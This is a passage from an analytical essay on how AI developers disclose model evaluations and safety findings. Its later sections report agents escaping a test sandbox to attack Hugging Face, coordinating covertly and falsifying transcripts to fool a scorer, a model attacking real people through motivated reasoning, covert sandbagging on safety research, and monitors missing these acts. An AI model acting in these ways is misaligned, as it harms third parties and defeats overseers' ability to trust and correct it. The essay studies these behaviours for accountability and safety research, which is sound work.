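It is better to follow the same companies over time. Wan and colleagues give the change since 2024 for eight of them. The changes range from a gain of 31 points for IBM to a loss of 37 for Mistral, and the average is a loss of about 6 points, rather than 17. Even this is hard to interpret because Mistral, for example, had moved from a flagship model that anyone could download to a closed one, and had also stopped writing its own report.

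The clearest evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously made public. AI21 Labs once disclosed how much text it used for training, and OpenAI once named Microsoft as its provider of computing power, but neither did so in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. These are only a few examples, but together with the lower scores at seven of the nine companies scored in both years, they suggest that transparency fell, though probably by much less than the headline figure.

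### Plenty about ability, less about danger

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. None disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap can make a model look better than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

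Five of the 100 questions are about risks and another five about safeguards within the model, so these topics have fairly little effect on a company's total score. A company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing its risk tests. IBM's score of 95 is also for a fairly small model family. IBM put the total cost of one model in that family at $10 million, and few people would expect the next dangerous capability to come from there.

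Even a full answer may not tell readers much. In its entry on risk tests, IBM gives a model's scores for seven kinds of harm, including violence and deception, and explains that high scores are good. All seven scores are between 0.81 and 0.87. The entry is clear and specific, but readers can't tell from the list what a worrying model would have scored.

### A virology test that showed no progress

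A narrower checklist can cover the evidence in more detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that developers should report about tests of a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. They include the number of questions, the scores of human experts, and what result would count as dangerous. At most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as the items for human graders and those for automatic ones.

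*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard, which all three researchers had helped to write, to three reports from the spring of 2025. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight.

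Combining the best parts of all three reports makes them look better than any one of them would to a reader. For its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic met 11 of 23, and Google met 5 of 19. Each developer also included something that others left out. For instance, Google gave margins of error for its virology result, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

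None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a full account of elicitation, so readers couldn't judge how hard the developer had tried to bring out the model's abilities. None included an example question either. Anthropic used 33 private questions about biological weapons, for instance, and readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something.

None of the developers said what results would have overturned its conclusion, either. This is probably the most serious omission, because readers can't tell whether any result would have changed the developer's mind. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results into a judgement. In November 2026, a year and a half later, thezvi was still asking what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's biology threshold.

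One virology result shows how much a missing explanation can matter. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

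To see how the harder format can bring out a difference, suppose that each question contains five statements and that a model judges each one independently. If it is right about a statement 81% of the time, it gets the whole question right

0.81⁵ ≈ 35%

of the time. If it is right about a statement 85% of the time, the figure is

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%.

A small improvement in judging statements then produces a nine-point gap. In the easier format, a model needs to recognise only one correct answer, and Reed and colleagues suggest that the test may no longer distinguish between good models.

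OpenAI openly stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. The questions also differed slightly between the two versions. But OpenAI did not explain that the easier format might conceal an improvement. It reported another biology test better, making clear that it had replaced multiple choice with open answers.

Google's omission was easier to fix. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was somewhat better but not whether it was capable enough to cause concern. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Still, it gives a very different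 impression of the model, and Google could have included it without revealing any secrets.

The comparison covers only three reports and one kind of danger, and Reed and colleagues say reasonable people might score some criteria differently. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 supports this, since Anthropic described its biology exercise in some detail.

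### How many claims readers can check

Other researchers have checked what supports individual claims in the documents. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models. Mahule judged 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, and the remaining 42% or so fell in between. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% judged well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

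Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims. One would expect a range of that width if all 412 claims were independent. But they come from only 92 documents, and a developer that supports one claim carefully probably supports its others carefully too, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The sample also provides little evidence about the long system cards of the leading developers, because most cards on Hugging Face are much shorter.

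Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* is more directly relevant to those developers. It audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, checking whether a reader could verify each claim using only the information released with it. A reader could do so for 21% of them, or about 13 claims. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions and a lack of access to what the developer had used to run the test. With so few claims, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept.

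A claim that outsiders can't verify may still be true. With the sandbox result for Mythos 5.2, for example, readers have to trust that Anthropic counted correctly, which takes less trust than believing it judged the risk correctly. These audits are therefore better evidence of how much readers have to take on trust than of how often developers are wrong.

### Safety wording and who wrote it

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined safety information for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Chae and colleagues also counted words associated with various risks, and the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts. One might expect more popular models to have fuller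 safety information if customers rewarded good documentation or if popularity brought more scrutiny.

The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When Chae and colleagues grouped cards with similar text, many groups corresponded to developers.

Chae and colleagues found that many model cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or observed failure. This suggests that much of the safety wording is boilerplate. A developer that puts the same warning on every model would put it on a dangerous one too, so readers learn almost nothing from it about a particular model.

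However, counting words can't separate a standard warning from a real test result. Cards can also be similar for good reason, since Qwen accounts for 96 of the 500 models and different sizes of the same model can reasonably share a description. A developer may also use more safety terms because it does more safety testing. The finding is strongest as evidence that popularity doesn't produce better disclosure.

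The kind of customers a company has may affect its transparency more than the number of customers does. In the Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, and so asks more questions before buying. But four companies are too few to confirm the pattern, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

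### How xAI came both first and last

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) put xAI among the best providers in December 2025, the same month that Wan and colleagues published the Index that put it last. The paper scored the documentation of 50 models automatically. For each topic, a program searched the web for public documents, and three language models judged by majority vote whether the information was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The whole evaluation cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic got about 80%, while most other providers got less than 60%.

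| | Transparency Index | Transparency Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| xAI model examined | Grok 3 | Grok 4.1, in the accompanying review of documents |
| Who scored | Two researchers, then the company could respond | Three language models |
| Weight of training data and computing | 29% | 20% |
| Weight of risks, safety tests and model safeguards | 10% | 49% |
| xAI's score | 14% | About 80% |
| Anthropic's score | 46% | About 80% |

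The different weights can't be the whole explanation. In the Index, xAI scored zero on both risks and model safeguards, so it would still have done badly even if Wan and colleagues had given those topics half of the marks.

xAI's documents had changed between the two models. After its late card for Grok 4, it published another for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Mamirov and colleagues describe the Grok 4.1 card as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which are the subjects that carry the most weight in their scheme. So a few pages on the right subjects could have raised the score considerably.

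They might still not justify 80%. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. If that is right, the card for Grok 4.1 cannot have been very thorough. Anthropic's cards were far longer and more detailed, yet the Atlas gave Anthropic and xAI roughly the same mark.

Automatic scoring may have contributed. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on their own questions, it found useful information the human team had missed, but also material that only looked relevant, and it often took an expert to tell the difference. Mamirov and colleagues argue that a majority vote of three language models makes superficial answers less likely to succeed. But the models read the same search results, so they may all make the same mistake, and the paper reports no comparison with human scorers.

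The two scores conflict so badly mainly because a count of topics depends on which topics are on the list and how much detail is enough. Neither count measures how informative the documents are. If xAI had found that its model deceived users in 50% of tests instead of 5%, and had reported this in equal detail, its transparency score would probably be the same, which is appropriate for a measure of openness. But the score would also stay the same if xAI replaced a demanding test with one that almost every dangerous model passes. A clean result would then be much weaker evidence of safety, as in the earlier example of strong and weak tests.

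*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a related problem in training-data policies, which it calls a specification gap: policymakers ask for information that wouldn't achieve what they want from disclosure. Developers can make the same mistake by treating a checklist as the goal. Mamirov and colleagues themselves warn that companies may focus on earning points in the heavily weighted sections and neglect the rest.

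Topic counts are still useful for finding gaps. If a report scores zero on risks, that is a good reason to ask the company what it tested, and a reader can confirm in minutes that the section is missing. A high score justifies much less confidence, because it shows only that the company published something on the topic.

### Long cards that are hard to compare

Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards containing roughly 476,000 words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the same project's online index, lists OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, at about 28,000 words. That is shorter than the average system card, so Anthropic's must have raised the average considerably.

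Comparing the length of single documents can be unfair to companies that spread their evidence over several. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's 124-page card for Claude 4 with Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, which was split into a short model card, a report on severe risks and a supplement on methods. Readers of Google's card learn that the model had not reached any of the company's critical thresholds, but they need the report to find out what those thresholds were and how Google tested for them.

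Samadi argues that length can make a document harder to understand, and that readers should look for a visible path from the test result to the decision rather than for length. Meta's report on its model Muse Spark, the most expansive document in Samadi's comparison, shows this path fairly well in one respect. Meta stated that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology probably reached the company's high-risk category before safeguards were applied, and that it considered the remaining risk acceptable afterward. Readers can therefore see that the case for release depends on the safeguards and look for evidence about them.

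Comparing two companies' cards is harder, because developers often choose different tests. Even when they use the same test, they may select different questions or give their models different tools and different amounts of time to reason. Many older tests have also become so easy that the best models get similar scores.

The reports' inconsistent layout also makes them hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they analysed, which included 100 cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names. A program can probably sort out the names, but it can't supply the results of a missing test. If one developer measures how often its model cheats and another measures only how often its model refuses harmful requests, a reader can't tell from those results which model is safer.

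### The case for leaving things out

The leading developers look quite generous compared with what the law requires. According to Wan and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to make little information public beyond a summary of training data. A developer that publishes 319 pages on its own models goes well beyond that, but it also gives critics far more to find fault with than a developer that publishes three pages.

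Percentages can make this worse. Suppose one developer publishes 20 claims, 8 of which readers can check, and another publishes only 2, both checkable. An audit would score them 40% and 100%, even though the first provided four times as many checkable claims. The low percentages in the studies by Mahule and Chaudhury are a reason to want better support for each claim, but a developer could also raise its percentage by leaving out claims that readers can't check.

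Some omissions protect the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because openness lets others hold a company to account but can also help people who want to do harm. Publishing test questions creates a different problem, since developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. Those models will then do well on the test without being any better at the task.

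Neither argument covers everything that developers leave out. Reed and colleagues think a developer could publish one example question with the pathogen's name removed, which would give away little and leave the rest of the test usable. If the details of elicitation are too sensitive to publish, STREAM gives credit for having an independent expert examine them and publicly confirm that the developer followed good practice.

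Companies often withhold information for commercial reasons as well. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions in the Index the same way, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage. Google argued more specifically that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors reconstruct its approach and help attackers look for weaknesses.

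Wan and colleagues are not fully persuaded. They point out that IBM answered every question about data and computing, and that eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft without obviously making theft easier. IBM is a weak precedent for the leading developers, because its training methods are probably worth less to a rival than those developers' methods are. The descriptions of theft protections are a better example, since companies might be expected to keep such information secret.

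Security is an especially weak reason for leaving out human scores that are already public, or the number of questions in a test. Knowing what result would have changed a developer's conclusion also seems unlikely to help an attacker. Reed and colleagues give a better reason for leaving that out, which is that the science is young and developers may need to weigh many pieces of evidence together. They suggest that developers publish an indicative, non-binding set of worrying results in advance, which they could revise as new information emerged.

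A developer may have given a regulator a good deal of information that it left out of public documents such as system cards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these documents from the private reports that developers must make under new rules in California, New York and the European Union. People outside the regulator usually can't tell whether it has the missing information.

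## Whether the reports' safety conclusions hold up

A developer can describe its tests fully and still draw a conclusion that the results do not support. Stein-Perlman made this charge against OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (June 2025). All three had published results from tests of dangerous abilities and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but they mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. Many of the scores were also high, which on these tests is evidence of danger.

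### From high scores to a claim of safety

OpenAI judged that o3 fell just short of its high-risk threshold for biology, writing that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 scored so well that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain why a model that answers laboratory questions as well as an expert would not be much help to a novice, and without that explanation its conclusion does not follow from the test results.

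High thresholds may be justified. A commenter on the post argued that real work requires long memory and learning on the job, and that these tests require neither. But if that is why o3 was safe, OpenAI's conclusion depended on weaknesses in o3 that none of the four tests measured.

The cybersecurity example is Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic named two kinds of exercise as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. In the first, Opus 4 solved the one easy challenge and one of three medium ones, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. For the second, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done well. Anthropic still said it had ruled out dangerous abilities, and readers could not tell how much better Opus 4 would have had to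 do to change that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google DeepMind's cybersecurity scores, which were low enough to suggest that its model was safe. But low scores are reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to do well.

### Scores that rise when someone else runs the test

Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6, on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had earlier reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable but did not explain why.

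Meta's case was more extreme. When other researchers repeated some of its cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still agreed with Meta that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown this.

Google DeepMind raised its own score. It had reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt at each task, and got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several. A jump of that size is not surprising. If a model succeeds on 15% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in eight attempts

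1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 73%

of the time. The higher figure is the better guide for users who can recognise a good answer, since they can keep trying until they get one. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries, on the grounds that somebody could probably turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one.

Stein-Perlman says these examples are cherry-picked, because developers keep most of their elicitation hidden. The examples show how large the error can be but not how often it happens.

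Much newer models have replaced all of these, and developers now justify their releases differently. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. Their arguments for release relied more on safeguards, meaning filters that block harmful answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model. Underestimating a model's ability matters less once the developer treats it as dangerous, but it still matters for abilities that the developer says the model lacks. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that letting an agent use more computing power in a test changes its measured ability, and even how fast the leading models seem to be improving.

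### Arguing from good behaviour

Developers in 2026 also argue that their models are unlikely to have harmful goals. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Mythos Preview, covers experience with earlier models, the monitoring of training, and whether the model could keep secrets or reason without leaving a trace. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet but said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company had released. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains how both can be true with Anthropic's comparison to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

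According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that the final model was "greatly improved", but reckless and deceptive behaviour did not seem to be "completely absent". A few bad incidents after release would be consistent with that, so it is hard to see what would refute a conclusion like this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on alignment tests.

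Small details of wording can matter a lot in such an argument. Three days after publishing the April report, Anthropic corrected a passage about red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard. The testers had attacked one key component of the system that monitors training, not the whole system. Anthropic listed the change at the front of the document, but readers of the first version would have thought the system was better tested than it was.

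Evaluation awareness weakens arguments from good behaviour more than arguments from lack of ability. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real situations, recognises a share a of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

m = r × (1 − a).

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time, except in tests it recognises, where it never misbehaves. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If the next model recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 1%, and that model will look twice as safe even though it behaves no better in real use.

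The formula also gives some idea of how much bad behaviour the model's awareness of being tested could hide. If Mythos 5.2's true rate in the sandbox test were 39%, the rate measured for Mythos 5, it would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios as tests and behave well because of it to produce the measured rate of 3.1%. That seems a lot, given that Anthropic found awareness connected to the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, although those came from other tests. If the true rate were 6%, the model would have to do so in only about half of the scenarios.

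Testers can try to make tests more realistic, but this is difficult because models notice a great deal. In one exercise, AISI put an agent in a sandbox and found that it could name the institute, infer who one of the human operators was and reconstruct a timeline of some of its research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a more successful attempt, with 297 scenarios in which models worked as research assistants inside an AI company. None of the tested models could reliably distinguish the tests from records of real use, but AISI still advised readers to interpret the results cautiously. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* also raises the possibility that a model might sabotage work only when it was confident of success, in which case it would behave well even in a test that it took for real use.

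Readers can also take bad results too seriously. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 AISI paper which found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and that researchers often exaggerated what the results meant. In the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4, for example, the researchers set out to get the model to commit blackmail and kept closing off its other options. They defended this as a way to find out what a model can do, but it gives little evidence of how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

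### The Hugging Face attack, as described in July and August

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. The public learned about it in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
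| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own, and had been looking for test solutions |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The more capable model was a research prototype, and the agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | The agents had coordinated on a secret message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI | One of its teams had seen message-board activity in late May |
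| 26 August | Researchers from METR and Redwood Research | About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored |

In July findings that it called preliminary, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face to obtain test solutions and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. But in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any of their tasks, but they thought the scorer would check how they had got it.

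OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day, partly agrees. Many agents had already had the right answer for days, and the scorer that OpenAI actually used did not check how they got it, so those agents could not have gained anything from the attack. But OpenAI described looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

If agents only want answers, a developer can hide the answers better, but agents that want to fool whoever marks the test have a reason to tamper with the records the developer relies on for its conclusions. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in altering their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they were trying to deceive the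 automatic scorer rather than people.

The July statement also made OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true, but the alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. A careful reader of the July statement could have learned that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies spoke, but not that OpenAI had missed the attack for a week.

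OpenAI was franker in August, when it admitted that the leaders who handled an earlier security incident on 5 July had not known about the message board that one of its teams had noticed in May. Forlini points out that OpenAI still did not publish the agents' instructions, so readers can't tell whether the instructions encouraged the agents to keep going regardless of the consequences. Hugging Face's report was a few pages shorter but contained more technical evidence. However, Fortune (2026) noted in July that Hugging Face had not named a piece of software important to the attack, which OpenAI then identified.

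The independent investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They mostly examined events from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though the three investigators stated that their report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. OpenAI also suggested changes, and they revised the emphasis and tone in places. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account of what it knew in May.

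### Two reports on Claude Mythos 5

In AISI's own tests from 25 to 28 July, some models from Anthropic and OpenAI targeted real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cybersecurity safeguards. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that AISI published a 35-page account within a week of discovering the problem. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. AISI wrote that it did not yet know to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

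Anthropic's first response focused more on testing than on its model. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said it was investigating and called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

Both organisations published their findings on 23 October. AISI had given Mythos 5 a summary of its actions and either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model attacked just as often when the summary made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It also agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. When it reasoned wrongly about whether its targets were real, it always concluded that they were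 simulated. AISI called this motivated reasoning because honest mistakes should sometimes have led the model to conclude that simulated targets were real.

Anthropic also replayed the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies to replays that began partway through a run that had already gone wrong. In AISI's original tests, only 10 of 122 runs included any such action. The other models were also continuing work that Mythos 5 had started, but the gap is still too large to ignore. In June, Anthropic's system card had described Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. A model can look ordinary on average and still be much worse in one kind of situation,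 so a summary like the one in the card would not have prepared readers for the replay results.

The two accounts largely agree about what happened. Anthropic added that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look justified. These statements can both be right if other monitors would have caught it, but outsiders can't check that, and OpenAI's monitoring had failed that same month.

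AISI's wider tests make Anthropic look somewhat better, because they found similar behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to AISI, Astra attacked in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Readers of Anthropic's assessment alone might have concluded that only Mythos 5 had the problem.

### Incidents that came out later

The number of known incidents kept rising after the first announcements. Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access on 30 July, and by September it was describing four, all from tests built by the same partner (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The company searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other cases as serious. However, the search could find only misbehaviour that involved the internet, and it depended on one Claude model judging the conduct of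 others.

On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. Fortune reported in October that the company had by then published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, before the July statement. The statement may still have been correct, since it was about severity and scale, but readers in July would have badly underestimated how often OpenAI's agents misbehaved.

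One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Such a breach can take a long time to find in old records, but a disclosure three months late is of little use to the people affected, however candid it is.

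Tests by outsiders can reveal differences that developers' own reports do not. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker with results from 25 scenarios in which agents could cheat.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
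| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The results are broadly consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI say about their newest models. The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra had some benefit. Fable 5.2's 4.1% is also close to the 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test of the same underlying model, but this may be a coincidence, because the two tests measure different things. Fable 5.2 cheated far more often in peralice's experiment. How often a model cheats depends heavily on the situation, so a single percentage isn't enough to judge whether a developer has described its model fairly.

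The two Google models suggest that a company's name is also a poor guide. Someone who chose Flash after hearing that Google's newer model rarely cheats would have got a model that cheated in most runs. Gray Swan's main advantage is that it gives every model the same scenarios and publishes the bad scores with the good ones. Developers can choose which results to publish. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on another Gray Swan test, which measures resistance to hidden malicious instructions, but a developer whose model did badly on that test could have left the result out. Models may recognise Gray Swan's scenarios as tests too, so readers should be as cautious about its low scores as about a developer's own.

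### When a developer reports against itself

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about GPT-6 Astra, a model it was already selling. The model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

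OpenAI made the finding look worse by adding that the gap had grown during training, that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour, and that it had not found the exact cause. It made the finding look better by adding that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors; the model's fault in those cases was hiding its reluctance.

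This finding also affects other disclosures, because developers increasingly use models to write tests and review transcripts, as Anthropic did in its search for incidents. If a model may quietly do that work badly, a clean result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than a flattering one because the speaker has little reason to make it unless it is true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have some embarrassing fault, and developers publish it in 30% of the cases where it exists and report it by mistake in 1% of the cases where it doesn't. They then publish 60 true admissions and 8 mistaken ones, so an admission is 88% likely to be true. Of the 932 models without an admission, 140 still have the fault, so the absence of an admission lowers the probability of a fault only from 20% to 15%. Readers can therefore believe a developer's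 admissions even if it hides most of its faults, but they should treat its silence as only weak evidence that a model doesn't have the fault.

Admissions vary in how far they go against the developer's interest. Hugging Face had already gone public and was investigating when OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack, so OpenAI may have gained by identifying itself first. OpenAI's statement also described the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to its models, which made the admission partly an advertisement. The report on GPT-6 Astra did less to advertise the model, because customers don't want one that secretly does poor work. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month, which made criticising the older model less damaging.

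Developers also choose which bad news to publish. They may prefer faults that they have fixed, that make interesting research or that their rivals probably share. Publishing a few can earn them a reputation for honesty that makes readers less suspicious of their other claims. The best evidence against this explanation would be an admission that cost the developer money and concerned a fault in a current model that the developer could not yet explain. OpenAI's November report comes closer to that than most. Readers should believe its figures, but they have no good reason to assume that this was the worst thing OpenAI had found.

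## What a model's account of itself can show

Outsiders can ask a model about its faults without waiting for its developer to publish them. Researchers have been testing when to believe the answers, and the results depend heavily on what the model is describing.

### Four subjects and a trained speaker

Self-reports differ in what anyone could check them against.

| What the model describes | Example | What could prove it wrong |
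|---|---|---|
| Its past conduct | "I ran all the tests" | Logs of what it did |
| Its knowledge | "I don't know who won" | Questions with known answers |
| Its reasoning | The steps it writes before an answer | Changing one input to see whether the answer moves |
| Its internal states | "I feel content" | Measurements of its internal activity |

Outsiders can test a model's knowledge themselves, but they seldom see an agent's full logs, and only the developer can measure internal activity in most leading models.

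Some developers collect reports on internal states through welfare interviews, which ask a model about its situation in case it has interests that matter morally. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model viewed its circumstances mildly positively and rated its mood much the same across automated interviews. The model most often expressed concern about the interviews themselves, often remarking that it might be answering positively only because training had taught it to. It said most consistently that it would not consent to training that shaped such answers.

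A model learns from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their feelings, and its developer then trains it to answer as the developer wants. As Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, it is hard to separate a model's self-reports from imitation of the introspection it has read. If training makes the model say it is content whatever is going on inside it, we learn nothing from the answer. This can happen even if the developer never meant to teach the model what to say about itself.

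Modest answers have the same problem. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time, on the grounds that it couldn't introspect. That may well be true, but a model can also say it because its training taught it to, just as training taught it to say it is a language model.

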